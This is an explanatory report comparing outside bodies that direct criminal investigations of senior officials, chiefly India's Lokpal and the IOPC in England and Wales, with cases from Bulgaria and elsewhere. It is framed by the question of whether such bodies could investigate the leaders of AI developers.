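# Outside bodies that direct investigations into senior officials, and whether they could investigate the leaders of AI developers

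## What it means to direct an investigation into a senior official

A directing body is an outside panel, commission or office with legal authority to tell police or prosecutors to open, conduct or continue an investigation. Some countries have created one for cases where the suspect is a senior official, such as a minister, police chief, judge or chief prosecutor. Several are judge-led, meaning that a serving or retired judge chairs them or judges hold a fixed share of the seats. Directing bodies exist because senior officials often control, fund or appoint the people who would have to investigate them. Leaders of private organisations can have similar power over anyone who looks into their conduct, so the design is also relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

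To pursue a criminal investigation, a detective needs a superior's agreement to spend months on the case, money and staff, and often a prosecutor's approval for a search or a charge. None of the people making these decisions has anything to lose by agreeing to investigate a burglar, but an interior minister may have chosen the police chief, and may set the police budget and have a say in promotions. Even if the minister threatens no one, everyone involved can see that a vigorous inquiry would hurt their career, and the easiest choice is to find that the allegation does not justify a full investigation.

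Job security for individual investigators only partly helps, because their unit can still be disbanded. In March 2021 a new attorney general in the Brazilian state of Rio de Janeiro disbanded GAESP, a unit of prosecutors that pursued serious crimes by police. The unit had no protection against this. Its prosecutors did have strong protection against dismissal, according to *Who Polices the Police?* (Scott and Lisitsyna, 2021), a study of eleven agencies that investigate police and other state agents.

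The problem is worst when the suspect runs the prosecution service. The European Court of Human Rights' *Kolevi v. Bulgaria* (2009) concerned the murder of a former deputy chief prosecutor. Nobody ever identified the attackers, and the court found the investigations insufficiently effective and independent. According to the Council of Europe's *Nine years after the Strasbourg Court's Kolevi judgment, still no progress* (2019), the court's case law requires anyone who conducts or supervises an investigation of the Chief Prosecutor to be institutionally, hierarchically and practically independent of that person. Moving the investigator to another office is not enough if the Chief Prosecutor can still give that investigator orders, or if the two have close personal ties. The requirement applies from the preliminary inquiry onward, which is the first limited check on whether an allegation justifies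 a full investigation. This matters because a loyal subordinate can end a case at this point, leaving very little written record.

Bulgaria created a special prosecutor for such cases in May 2023. The first holder of the post took office that December and left two years later without bringing preliminary charges, the step that opens a formal investigation in Bulgarian law. New Eastern Europe (2025) reported numerous accusations that she had shielded the Chief Prosecutor. A flaw in the law may also explain the lack of charges. *Council of Ministers decisions*, a report by the Bulgarian news agency BTA, describes a later bill whose drafters admitted that the law referred to a provision that did not exist, and that this gap had blocked the mechanism in practice. The bill would put a randomly chosen supreme court judge over the special prosecutor. The lack of charges doesn't show which explanation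 is right, but the episode shows that an outside investigator with a clear mandate can produce nothing, and that someone must be able to ask why when that happens.

### From receiving complaints to prosecuting

Outside bodies differ greatly in what they can do. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Handbook on police accountability, oversight and integrity* (2011) describes a "post box" model, in which the body passes a complaint to the police and can do nothing further. A few bodies can take a suspect to court. India's Lokpal, a partly judicial panel with authority over federal investigators, falls between these two. Its founding Act is available on Courtbook, a legal database.

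| Power | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Receive complaints | A "post box" body forwards each complaint to the police | UNODC |
| Review a finished investigation | A board reads the closed police file and asks the police to correct faults | UNODC |
| Refer | Kenya's police oversight authority sends recommendations to the chief public prosecutor, who decides | Scott and Lisitsyna |
| Supervise | A monitoring authority watched over a police inquiry into nine deaths at the hands of British special forces | Scott and Lisitsyna |
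| Direct | The Lokpal gives directions to federal investigators in cases it has sent them | Courtbook |
| Investigate with its own staff | Ontario's Special Investigations Unit leads the inquiry when police cause a death or serious injury | Scott and Lisitsyna |
| Prosecute | The director of Norway's police investigation bureau decides on prosecution for crimes carrying up to ten years in prison | Scott and Lisitsyna |

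A body can have several of these powers but lack a basic one. When Scott and Lisitsyna studied Georgia's State Inspector's Service, it had its own investigators and exclusive jurisdiction over certain crimes by state agents, but it needed the approval of the prosecutor's office to search premises or seize evidence. In Ontario, the unit's director lays the charge, and a separate team of prosecutors conducts the trial.

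*External police oversight agencies* (2023), a study that the Défenseur des droits, the French rights ombudsman, helped to fund, compared 25 agencies in 20 countries. All of them handle complaints and can make recommendations, but very few can make decisions on discipline or prosecution. Scott and Lisitsyna chose eleven agencies as promising examples for *Who Polices the Police?* (2021), and only the Norwegian and Israeli ones could prosecute their own cases, according to the Open Society Foundations' summary of the study.

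Most outside bodies therefore rely on referring matters to police or prosecutors, who decide for themselves what to do. In Trinidad and Tobago, for example, the Police Complaints Authority investigates an officer and recommends a prosecution to the Director of Public Prosecutions. If the Director agrees, the case goes back to the police to lay the charge, and the police often conduct a second investigation. Jamaica's equivalent, INDECOM, avoided this dependence for some years by laying its own charges, until the Privy Council in London ruled in 2020 that INDECOM had no authority to charge or to substitute its judgment for that of the prosecution service.

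Referral has some value, particularly when backed by publicity. Scott and Lisitsyna recommend that prosecutors who decline a case give written reasons, which the head of the outside body may then publish. A prosecutor who owes their job to the suspect will find it harder to decline on a weak excuse if they have to write it down. But the prosecutor can still decline, and a power to direct an investigation removes that option at the investigation stage.

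### What a direction covers

First, a directing body can open the case. Investigators then have a duty to report on the allegation, even if they would have preferred to leave it alone.

Directing an investigation can also include controlling who carries it out. In England and Wales, where a watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), can take charge of police investigations, regulations bar anyone who works directly or indirectly under the suspect's management from taking the case. The IOPC also covers complaints against tax officers. *CECCG16200*, a guidance page from the British tax authority, HMRC, describes an older form of this control, in which HMRC or police staff investigate and the IOPC can require HMRC to get its approval before appointing an investigator.

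Under the same guidance, the IOPC sets the terms of reference, which define the events and people the inquiry will cover. The scope can determine the outcome of a case before anyone gathers evidence. For example, if an inquiry covers only whether a minister's aide took a payment, investigators may never examine what the minister knew.

Once an investigation has begun, a directing body may order further steps, such as an interview the team has put off or a request for bank records. It may also be able to keep a case open. The IOPC's *Policy on reopening investigations* describes a power to have a matter investigated again even after the final report has reached the official who decides on it.

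A direction usually does not dictate the result of an investigation. Section 25 of the Lokpal's Act gives the panel powers of superintendence and direction, but forbids it to use them to make an agency "investigate and dispose of any case in a particular manner". One reason for such a limit, given in UNODC's account of operational independence, is that police must be free to use professional judgment. Otherwise, whoever gives them orders can turn them against opponents or away from friends. A panel that could order investigators to find a minister guilty would have the same power that made ministers dangerous to investigate. However, the Indian wording also covers how an agency investigates, so an agency could argue that the panel may not give very detailed orders about method either.

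Direction has a further weakness, which the European Court of Human Rights identified in *Kelly v. United Kingdom*, the case about the nine deaths. An independent authority had supervised the inquiry, but the court held that this was not a sufficient safeguard when the investigators were "police officers connected, albeit indirectly, with the operation under investigation". Scott and Lisitsyna take the judgment to mean that an outside body must carry out the investigation itself. The judgment can also be read more narrowly, since the court objected to officers who were connected with the operation. On that reading, a directing body can pass the test if it controls who investigates and picks people with no tie to the suspect. A body that can set the scope and demand progress reports, but must accept whichever team the force offers, would probably fail.

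### Crime, misconduct and fitness for office

Suppose a police chief gives a contract to a firm that a relative owns. This raises three separate questions, which public argument tends to treat as one. The first is whether the chief committed a crime, such as taking a bribe. The second is whether the chief broke a code of conduct, for instance by failing to declare the relative's ownership. A code of conduct is a set of written rules, and breaking them can bring punishment even if there was no crime. The third is whether the chief should stay in charge of the police.

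A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. For a disciplinary finding that an official breached a code, UNODC says a balance of probabilities is enough, meaning that the breach is more likely than not. A conviction can lead to prison, while the most severe disciplinary penalty in nearly all countries is dismissal. Starting an investigation requires much less evidence than a conviction does, and even a charge requires only something like a reasonable prospect of conviction.

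Judging whether an official is fit for office usually involves no standard of proof. It is a judgment about trust and competence, generally made by whoever appointed the official or by a parliament. Limits on the grounds for removal, and the size of the vote required, protect against abuse. The Venice Principles are European standards for ombudsmen that Scott and Lisitsyna would extend to heads of investigative agencies. They allow removal only for reasons such as incapacity or misconduct, narrowly interpreted. Under them, the parliamentary majority for removal should be at least as large as the one needed to call an election.

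The three questions can therefore have different answers without contradiction. An officer acquitted in court may still be unsuitable for police service, and UNODC accepts dismissal in that case if the disciplinary findings support it. Similarly, when a minister announces that prosecutors have found no crime, this answers only one of the three questions.

The order in which a body investigates misconduct and crime also matters. An employee facing discipline may have to hand over notebooks and other work records, even incriminating ones, while a criminal suspect has no such duty. UNODC warns that this makes it a problem to use disciplinary material in a criminal case, and some countries suspend the disciplinary process until the criminal one is over. Rushing to establish misconduct can damage a later prosecution, but waiting for the prosecution may leave the official in post for years.

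### Borrowing police or hiring investigators

A body that directs existing police does not need its own detectives. The usual argument for this arrangement is that the police already have the skills. Scott, who once ran Ontario's unit, and Lisitsyna concede that it is very difficult to learn criminal investigation without having worked for the state. They cite a review of Canadian agencies by Richard Rosenthal, who used to head one. He found none that refused to employ former police. Agencies can train newcomers, but this is slow. Trainees at the IOPC spend 12 to 18 months learning the work.

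Serving officers also already have powers of arrest and search. A legislature has to pass a statute to give civilians those powers. The IOPC's *Our investigations* (2020) confirms that its own investigators have the powers of a constable in criminal cases. Police witnesses may also talk more readily to other police, an argument that recurs in *Police Investigating Police*, a literature review for the Civilian Review and Complaints Commission for the RCMP, which handles complaints against Canada's federal police.

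Using civilian investigators instead of police does not clearly save money. KPMG's *Feasibility of an Independent System for Investigating Complaints Against the Police* (2000), written for the British government, compared all-civilian teams with teams in which half the members were serving police officers on loan. The mixed teams cost more to staff because police officers are expensive, but the all-civilian model needed a permanent reserve of investigators for busy periods, whereas a mixed body could call in extra officers. KPMG preferred the mixed model. Even with mixed teams, its proposed body would cost about £14 million a year and take on only about 1,000 of the roughly 18,000 complaint investigations then carried out annually.

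A drawback of using seconded police officers is divided loyalty. KPMG worried that they would defer to rank and that one team would have two chains of command. It expected secondments to last two or three years, after which officers would return to their force. That may be tolerable when the suspect is a constable, but if the suspect is the chief of police, the chief or the chief's friends may still be running the force when the officer returns. As precautions, KPMG suggested a civilian in charge of every case, a veto over which officers the force sends, and perhaps no seconded officers in the most sensitive interviews. Israel's experience suggests that precautions may not be enough. Its attorney general acknowledged that seconded officers were compromising the independence of the unit that investigates police, and announced an end to the practice.

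Scott and Lisitsyna would allow an outside body to employ former officers but not seconded ones. Former officers should preferably be a minority of the staff and should never handle a case about their old agency. Northern Ireland's Police Ombudsman went further when it started, recruiting experienced investigators from as far away as Australia and Hong Kong. Former officers can remain loyal to the police after they retire, and the Canadian review discusses research on "capture", in which they gradually bend a civilian body toward the police point of view. It also cites a study by Herzog, which found that senior officers identified much less with rank-and-file values.

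Nobody has good data on which arrangement works better. *Police Investigating Police* (Commission for Public Complaints Against the RCMP), the final report of the same Canadian project, found almost no case studies of investigations under the various models. *A comparison of independent police complaint bodies* (Johansen, Lennon and colleagues, 2025) still describes the available data as generally incompatible or absent. Most of this literature also concerns deaths and injuries caused by ordinary officers, and Scott and Lisitsyna left out bribery altogether, whereas ministers more often face allegations about money. The skills argument for borrowing police is probably weaker in those cases, because tax and customs services also train people to trace payments.

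In practice, money may determine whether a body can use its own investigators. The Défenseur des droits study found that agencies with more formal independence tended to have fewer staff for the number of police they oversee, and that none of the 25 agencies combined strong independence with ample resources. Northern Ireland's ombudsman had 22 employees per thousand police officers, while France's had 0.05. The researchers could not control for much with so few agencies, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Still, a body with France's staffing would need someone else's investigators to carry out a serious criminal investigation.

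### The choice of cases

Few bodies can direct an investigation, and looking only at those would not show what the power adds. The Lokpal can direct federal investigators, and the IOPC can direct police forces. In France, judges decide whether prosecutors must pursue a minister. The United States and South Korea have instead appointed separate prosecutors for the highest officials. The International Criminal Court and South Africa are included for comparison because their judges can assess or refer allegations but cannot direct an investigation. Outside investigators have also examined leaders of trade unions and companies who, like the people who run AI developers, held no public office.

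## India's Lokpal: a half-judicial panel with authority over federal investigators

Indian judges supervised investigations of powerful people years before Parliament gave that work to a panel. The interrogation of an alleged militant arrested in Delhi in March 1991 led the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the federal agency that handles major corruption cases, to raid the premises of a businessman named Jain and his relatives. Officers found two diaries and two notebooks with detailed accounts of payments to people listed only by their initials, which matched those of senior politicians and bureaucrats. The CBI did not act on the diaries for more than two years. In October 1993 the journalist Vineet Narain and others asked the Supreme Court to order the CBI to investigate.

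The usual remedy is a mandamus, a court order to perform a legal duty. The judges thought a single order would be futile against an agency this reluctant, so they kept the case open, issued directions along the way and made the CBI report back. They called this "continuing mandamus". From December 1994 the CBI's director had to supervise the investigation personally. In March 1996 the court barred the agency from taking instructions from, or reporting to, anyone with a personal interest in the outcome, even someone with administrative control over the CBI, such as the prime minister. If the CBI wanted to drop the case against a suspect, it first had to satisfy the court that it had done its duty.

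The judges gave no opinion on any suspect's guilt and stopped supervising each investigation once the CBI filed a charge sheet, the document that brings an accusation before a trial court. Their supervision eventually made the unwilling agency file 34 charge sheets against 54 people. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Vineet Narain & Others Vs. Union of India & Another* (1997), trial courts then discharged many of the accused at the outset because they saw no case to answer. The judges inferred that the investigation, the prosecution or both had been deficient.

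The court did not want every such matter to come before it, so it also ordered permanent changes. It gave the Central Vigilance Commission, an existing anti-corruption watchdog, superintendence over the CBI, and set a minimum term of two years for the CBI's director. It struck down a government instruction that required the CBI to get a ministry's permission before beginning an inquiry into a senior civil servant. A lawyer assisting the court asked for something like the American independent counsel, but the judges replied that the time for "these drastic steps" had not come.

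An official reform commission had recommended a Lokpal three decades earlier, in 1966, according to the Delhi High Court's *Mahua Moitra versus Lokpal of India* (2025). *Vineet Narain* added an official finding that the CBI failed whenever suspects were powerful, and a tested arrangement in which an outsider demands progress but does not rule on the merits. But Parliament brought back a version of the permission rule in 2003. After mass protests against corruption in 2011, Parliament passed the Lokpal and Lokayuktas Act 2013. (Lokayuktas are the equivalent bodies in the states.) The Act gave a standing panel, the Lokpal, authority over the CBI in cases the panel refers to it, and let the panel, instead of the government, decide whether a prosecution may go ahead.

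### Members and jurisdiction

The Lokpal has a chairperson and up to eight members, half of them judicial. Fortune IAS Circle (2025), a guide for civil service candidates, lists former Supreme Court judges and former chief justices of High Courts as eligible for the judicial seats. The President appoints the chairperson and members on the advice of a committee, which according to C4S Courses, another study guide, consists of the prime minister, the Speaker of the lower house, the leader of the opposition, the Chief Justice of India and an eminent jurist. The Speaker usually comes from the governing side, so the government usually has two of the five votes on who will supervise investigations of its ministers.

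Members are hard to remove. They serve for five years or until the age of 70. Under section 37 of the Act, a member can be removed for misbehaviour only if at least 100 members of parliament sign a petition, the President refers the matter to the Supreme Court, and the court finds against the member after an inquiry. The President can remove a member without the court only on narrow grounds such as insolvency, outside paid work or infirmity.

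Although the government cannot dismiss the Lokpal's members, it can fail to appoint them. The Act came into force in January 2014, but the first chairperson took office only in March 2019, according to BharatNotes' *What is Lokpal and Lokayuktas?*. The government blamed part of the delay on the lack of a recognised leader of the opposition to sit on the selection committee, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that appointments could proceed without one. The first chairperson left in May 2022, and an acting chairperson, who signed the Lokpal of India's *Annual Report 2021-22*, ran the body until March 2024. The Lokpal therefore had a permanent head for little more than three of its first ten years.

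The Lokpal can look into alleged corruption by ministers, members of parliament, civil servants of every grade and people who run bodies funded by the central government. It can also look into past and present prime ministers, but section 14 sets special conditions. The Lokpal may not inquire into an allegation against a prime minister that relates to international relations, security, public order, atomic energy or space. For any other allegation, the chairperson and all the members must consider the complaint together, and two-thirds of them must approve an inquiry. They hold the inquiry in private, and if they dismiss the complaint, the records stay secret. The security exclusion could matter a great deal, because a prime minister's lawyers would argue that it covers a bribe paid for an arms contract, even though such a bribe is an ordinary crime.

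Whether the Act also covers judges is disputed. In January 2025 the Lokpal considered complaints that a sitting High Court judge had tried to influence two other judges in favour of a private company. It decided that it had jurisdiction because the Act covers members of any body established by an Act of Parliament, and a statute had established the High Court in question. It sent the complaints to the Chief Justice of India for guidance without examining the allegations. The Supreme Court took up the order on its own initiative and stayed it in February 2025. Even if the Supreme Court upholds the order, the Lokpal might be able to order an investigation of a judge but not authorise the prosecution. Section 23 exempts from its power over prosecutions anyone whose removal procedure is in the Constitution, which includes High Court judges.

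### One complaint, stage by stage

In October 2023 a member of parliament from the governing party complained to the Lokpal about Mahua Moitra, an opposition member. The complaint alleged that Moitra had given a businessman in Dubai her login for the parliamentary website, so that he could post questions in her name, and had taken money and gifts in return. Moitra denies taking anything in exchange for questions. Her lawyers told the Delhi High Court that the CBI had found the alleged cash payments unsubstantiated. The lower house expelled her in December 2023, and voters re-elected her in 2024.

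The court's judgment sets out the dates of the case, which can be compared with the limits in the Act.

| Stage | Limit in the Act | The Moitra complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary inquiry | Report within 60 days of referral; whole inquiry ordinarily within 90 days, extendable by 90 | Lokpal referred it to the CBI on 8 November 2023; CBI reported on 15 February 2024 |
| Hearing and decision | None | Lokpal ordered a full investigation on 19 March 2024 |
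| CBI investigation | Six months, extendable by up to six months at a time | CBI reported on 30 June 2025 |
| Sanction for prosecution | None | Lokpal approved a charge sheet on 12 November 2025 |
| Trial in a special court | One year, extendable to two at most | Not begun |

The Lokpal can have its own inquiry staff or an outside agency conduct the preliminary inquiry. Either must ask both the official and the "competent authority" for comments. The competent authority is usually the official's superior, and for a minister it is the prime minister. This warns the suspect early and lets the competent authority speak up for them. The Lokpal has noticed the second problem, and in a 2025 circular it told competent authorities to stop giving opinions on whether allegations were true, according to The Hitavada's *Corruption complaints sans prescribed format won't be entertained*.

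At least three members then hear the official and decide whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough initial evidence to continue. If so, they can order an investigation or tell the official's employer to start disciplinary proceedings. If they close the case, they can also proceed against the complainant, who faces up to a year in prison if the complaint was false.

The Lokpal has no investigators of its own for the next stage, so it has to direct an agency, normally the CBI, to investigate. The Delhi High Court saw this as a safeguard because someone outside the Lokpal checks its inquiry staff's work. But the CBI remains under the central government's administrative control, which caused the problem in *Vineet Narain*.

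When the CBI has finished, at least three Lokpal members read its report and the written comments on it, then decide whether to grant sanction for prosecution, the formal permission that the law requires before a court can try an official. This is probably the Act's largest transfer of power, since the decision used to lie with the government or the official's competent authority, according to ThePrint. In Moitra's case the Lokpal took 25 months to reach this stage, most of which went on the CBI investigation. The Act lets the Lokpal extend the time limit for an investigation by six months any number of times, as long as it records its reasons, so the Lokpal has to review a slow investigation but doesn't have to end it.

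### The dispute over sanction

Moitra challenged the Lokpal's November 2025 order mainly on the ground that it had ignored her written arguments and documents, and the option of closing the case. The High Court rejected this. It held that the Lokpal may consider only the investigation report and the written comments at that stage, and that the Lokpal had gone beyond the Act by granting her an oral hearing. This is difficult to reconcile with an earlier ruling that the same judgment quotes with approval, in which the court called a hearing after the investigation mandatory.

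The court nevertheless set the order aside for a different reason. The Lokpal had allowed the CBI to file a charge sheet but had put off deciding whether the prosecution could begin. It argued that the charge sheet might differ from the report it had read, so it should see the final version first. The judges held that the Act requires only one sanction for prosecution. They said a second would let the Lokpal halt a prosecution it had already approved, and so take over a decision that belongs to the trial court. They asked the Lokpal to reconsider sanction within a month, following their reading of the Act. They did not order it to grant sanction, although Hindustan Times' *SC stays HC directive to Lokpal on sanction for CBI charge sheet* reported that they had.

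The Lokpal appealed to the Supreme Court, which in March 2026 suspended the instruction to reconsider. The judges initially thought the High Court had misread the Act, according to Hindustan Times. Telegraph India's *Cash for query* reported that one of them added that the court was not permitting a prosecution for now. In July the court made the home ministry a party. On 1 September 2026 it adjourned the case because nobody had appeared for the government, according to The New Indian Express' *SC defers hearing on Lokpal's plea in cash-for-query scam* (2026). Nearly three years after the complaint, no court had begun to consider whether Moitra had committed a crime.

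The CBI changed sides. In the High Court, its lawyer defended the Lokpal's two-step approach. In the Supreme Court, its lawyer supported the High Court's interpretation, according to Rediff's *SC stays part of HC order in Mahua Moitra cash-for-query case* (2026). Both lawyers were law officers of the central government. The CBI may have changed its mind after losing in the High Court. Still, the Lokpal's authority over the CBI covers how it handles a case, but not what it argues in court about the Lokpal's own powers.

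### What section 25 lets the Lokpal order

The Lokpal's powers of superintendence and direction under section 25 cover only matters it has referred to the CBI. If the CBI already has a file on a minister, the Lokpal has no authority over that file until someone complains and the Lokpal refers the matter to the CBI.

In a case it has referred to the CBI, the Lokpal can make the agency open an inquiry it would have preferred to avoid, demand status reports, and set the timetable. When the CBI asked for three more months for the preliminary inquiry into Moitra, the Lokpal allowed less than two. Under section 25(3), the government also needs the Lokpal's approval to transfer any CBI officer working on a referred case. This guards against one of the oldest ways of ending an investigation, which is to promote the investigator or post them elsewhere. However, nothing in section 25 lets the Lokpal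 choose the officers, so it may have to accept a bad team.

Section 25 also bars the Lokpal from dictating how an investigation is conducted, so it is unclear whether the panel could, for example, order an interview with a named witness. The Lokpal reads its own powers broadly, and said in its Moitra order that it could send investigators back to matters they had overlooked or handled badly, even after they had submitted the final report. The High Court agreed that the Lokpal has ample powers during an investigation, but held that it had misread section 25 and that its only task after the report is to evaluate the result. If that view prevails, the Lokpal will need staff who follow the case closely enough to spot gaps while the CBI is still investigating.

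A case against India's top defence official, Defence Secretary Rajesh Kumar Singh, tests whether the Lokpal can proceed when investigators think the allegations are unsupported. The complaint concerned promotions at a government productivity council. According to Singh's petition, the CBI's preliminary inquiry found the allegations against him unsubstantiated. The Lokpal proceeded anyway. In November 2025 the Delhi High Court quashed its first order because the Lokpal had described the conduct as "bordering on corruption" without recording a view that there was a prima facie case of an actual offence. The Lokpal tried again in October 2026 with the same seven members. On 19 November the court stayed the new proceedings, according to Asianet Newsable's *Delhi High Court Stays Lokpal Proceedings Against Defence Secretary* (2026). Singh says he took charge of the department only after the promotions,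 and the stay lasts until a hearing in January, according to Business Standard's *Delhi HC stays Lokpal proceedings against Defence Secretary Rajesh Singh*.

The Act does not make the CBI's view binding, and a panel that had to accept every finding of "no case" would be of little use against a timid agency. But Singh may be innocent, and a panel that can reopen the question indefinitely could keep an official under suspicion for years. The High Court's requirement of a recorded prima facie finding is a sensible compromise, as long as courts enforce it quickly. ETV Bharat's *SC Notice To Lokpal On Plea Against HC Verdict* (2026) reports that, in a related case, the Supreme Court agreed in November 2026 to consider whether the Lokpal must hear an official even before sending a notice to show cause. This time the court let the Lokpal's proceedings continue.

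### The record so far

Few complaints lead to prosecution. The Lokpal had received 6,955 complaints by about October 2025, according to SuperKalam, a study site that summarised a newspaper report. By late 2025 it had ordered 289 preliminary inquiries and approved seven prosecutions, according to The Wire's *Drastic Decrease in Complaints Received by Lokpal*. That is about one approval for every thousand complaints.

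Most of the few prosecutions have not involved the senior officials Parliament designed the Act for. ThePrint searched 620 orders on the Lokpal's website and found five that approved prosecution. Three concerned bank officials, including a branch manager at the State Bank of India.

The most recent official figures come from a minister's reply to Parliament, reported in The Pioneer's *Lokpal logs 389 corruption complaints in 2025-26* (2026). The Lokpal registered 166 complaints in 2023-24, 292 in 2024-25 and 389 in the first eleven months of 2025-26, and disposed of 161, 260 and 336 in those periods. These totals are rising but remain far below 2021-22, when the Lokpal considered more than 2,200 complaints after deciding to accept ones that were not on the official form. This is how the Lokpal can describe a rise and The Wire a drastic fall. In its 2025 circular, the Lokpal required the form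 again. These rule changes make the number of complaints a poor guide to public confidence.

The Lokpal of India closes most complaints quickly. Of the 23 it closed in March 2025, 14 had been open for less than three months. But one dated from August 2020 and had reached only the preliminary inquiry, which should take six months at most under the Act.

India's 2025-26 national budget set aside about ₹44 crore (roughly $5 million) for the Lokpal. This pays for the panel and its staff. The CBI, which costs far more, is funded separately. The Lokpal drew ridicule that year for issuing a tender to buy luxury cars, and it later cancelled the tender.

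### Why so few prosecutions?

Critics fault the Lokpal for rejecting complaints on technicalities. SuperKalam's summary also notes that the Lokpal has no annual report online after the one for 2021-22 and that it set up its prosecution wing only in June 2025. A parliamentary committee has asked for the status of the inquiry and prosecution wings and a timetable for a dedicated special court, according to The Wire's *Parliamentary panel asks Lokpal to clarify status of its inquiry prosecution wings*. For now, existing special judges for corruption cases try the Lokpal's cases.

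Tewari (2026), in *Lokpal Must Act, Not Just Wait*, blames the Act. The Lokpal depends on complaints, and the people who know about high-level corruption have good reasons not to complain. A junior officer fears retaliation, a contractor wants the next contract, and whoever benefited from an unlawful decision will keep quiet. Tewari wants Parliament to let the Lokpal start a preliminary inquiry on its own initiative, based on audit findings or signs of unexplained wealth. This would help with cases that citizens cannot document. It would also let a panel whose selection committee includes the prime minister choose freely whom to pursue, which would give the opposition reason to worry.

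The Lokpal's chairperson, A. M. Khanwilkar, a retired Supreme Court judge, defended its record at an event in January 2026. He said benches were sitting more often and few complaints were left pending, according to Outlook India's *Corruption Complaints Have Risen Steadily Over the Past Two Years* (2026). He also said that "true justice demands patience, not performance". The Lokpal held the event in its own offices because of budget limits. It maintains that the Act gives it no power to review its own orders when complainants want a closed case reconsidered.

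A low backlog does not prove the critics wrong, because a body can keep its backlog low by closing cases that deserved an investigation. The Lokpal's rulings are better evidence that it reads what investigators send it. Between April 2024 and February 2025, it ruled on 54 preliminary inquiry reports, rejecting ten and accepting seven only in part. In the same period it ordered 16 investigations and granted four sanctions, more than half of all those it had granted up to late 2025. It accepted all five full investigation reports it ruled on, perhaps because the CBI did them well or because the Lokpal was less able to find fault with a long criminal file.

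The courts account for only a small part of the delay. In one official list of 68 pending complaints, the Lokpal attributed the delay in two to stays by the Delhi High Court. But court challenges have held up the cases against Moitra and the Defence Secretary, two of the most prominent people the Lokpal has pursued. Such people can afford to challenge every step in court, and the Act's ambiguities give them many grounds for doing so.

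## England and Wales: a watchdog that can take charge of police investigators

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, can reject the investigator a force proposes or use its own staff instead, whereas the Lokpal has to work with whichever officers the CBI assigns to a case. The IOPC covers chief constables and the elected officials who oversee them, but not ministers.

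Unlike the Lokpal, the IOPC has no seats for judges. Part 2 of the Police Reform Act 2002 gives decisions on cases to one person, the Director General, whom the Crown appoints. The board has at least six other members and must have a non-executive majority. It sets strategic aims, oversees finances and gives advice, but a code of practice must reflect the principle that the Director General decides independently. The code must also provide for a written record whenever the Director General goes against the board's advice.

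Nobody who has served as a police officer in the United Kingdom can be Director General. The ban also covers anyone who has worked under a chief constable's direction, and former officers of the National Crime Agency, which pursues organised crime. An appointment that breaks the ban has no effect. Former police officers can work as ordinary investigators, but in the IOPC's *Director General Scheme of Delegation* (2025), the Director General, Rachel Watson, also closed the top tier of director posts to them. People with recent or senior police experience are generally ineligible for the next two tiers.

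These rules guard against loyalty to the police, but not against influence from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, which funds the IOPC. In *Independent Review of the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC)*, Fairfield (2023) calculated that the Home Office's plans would cut the IOPC's budget by 34% in real terms over seven years. A home secretary cannot stop a particular investigation, but can reduce the number of investigations by cutting the budget.

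### Three modes of investigation

Police forces refer cases to the IOPC, which decides whether each one needs an investigation and, if so, which of three kinds. In a local investigation, the force investigates by itself. In a directed investigation, police officers investigate under the IOPC's direction and control. In an independent investigation, the IOPC uses its own investigators.

| | Local | Directed | Independent |
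|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers evidence | The force's investigators | A police or National Crime Agency officer | IOPC staff |
| Who controls the inquiry | The force | The IOPC | The IOPC |
| Who decides whether an officer has a case to answer | The force | The IOPC | The IOPC |
| Who brings disciplinary proceedings | The force | The force, if the IOPC orders it | The force, if the IOPC orders it |

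The *Police Reform Act 2002* sets the order in which the Director General must consider the modes. The Director General first decides whether the seriousness of the case and the public interest allow the force to investigate by itself. If they do not, the case becomes an independent investigation unless a directed one would be more appropriate. The Director General must keep a directed case under review and take it over if an independent investigation becomes more appropriate, and may, but need not, hand the case back to the force. Until 2020 the law also allowed a weaker mode in which the watchdog only supervised the police, similar to the arrangement that the European Court of Human Rights found insufficient in *Kelly*.

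The IOPC's Assessment Unit normally chooses the mode of investigation. Fairfield found that the unit's analysts typically got two weeks of induction training and had about three hours to assess each referral before a senior manager decided. Fairfield doubted this was enough, given how much depends on the choice.

### A directed investigation from start to finish

The force keeps some control when the IOPC directs an investigation, because the "appropriate authority" still appoints the investigator. That authority is normally the head of the force, but if the head is the suspect, it is the local policing body, which in most areas is an elected police and crime commissioner. Under the *Police Reform Act 2002*, the Director General can insist on approving each candidate before the appointment and can demand a replacement at any time, but cannot name the investigator.

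Investigators of a senior officer must come from a different force. If the officer is the Commissioner or Deputy Commissioner of London's Metropolitan Police, the Home Secretary nominates the investigator, though the Director General can refuse the nominee. The Home Secretary also advises the Crown on who should be Commissioner, so a politician with a stake in the Commissioner's reputation helps to choose the investigator.

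Once appointed, the investigator works under the Director General's direction and control for that case and must report on progress. According to Fairfield, the IOPC sets the scope and investigative strategy and checks the team's decision logs. The IOPC's *Statutory guidance on the police complaints system* says the terms of reference should be tightly drawn and, where appropriate, state what the team will not investigate.

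The IOPC assesses how serious an officer's alleged conduct would be if proved. An officer under investigation for serious misconduct normally receives written notice of the allegation, but the IOPC can withhold it if it might prejudice the inquiry. The Lokpal's preliminary inquiry, by contrast, must ask the suspect for comments. The officer must attend a misconduct interview, and failing to attend can itself breach professional standards. The officer does not have to answer questions, but silence may count against them if they later rely on something they could have mentioned. If a case lasts longer than 12 months, the IOPC must write to the local policing body to explain the delay and set out its next steps, and must do so again every six months.

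When the investigation ends, the police investigator writes the report and submits it to the IOPC. If the two disagree about its contents, the IOPC can attach its own views. The IOPC then decides whether the report indicates a crime that prosecutors should consider. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, decides whether to bring a charge. Normally no prosecution can begin until the report is finished, but the prosecution service can make an exception, for example when a witness is in poor health.

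On discipline, the IOPC asks for the appropriate authority's views, usually within 28 days, and then decides whether the officer has a case to answer. If it decides there should be disciplinary proceedings, the appropriate authority must bring them and see them through to a proper conclusion. The IOPC can therefore direct both the investigation and the disciplinary charge, but it can only refer a case for criminal charges.

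### Heads of police forces and the people who oversee them

The local policing body must refer every "conduct matter" about the head of a force to the IOPC. A conduct matter is a case in which nobody has complained, but something indicates that a person may have committed a crime or behaved in a way that would justify disciplinary proceedings. Once it is clear that a case must be referred, the policing body has until the end of the next day to refer it. The IOPC must then choose either a directed or an independent investigation.

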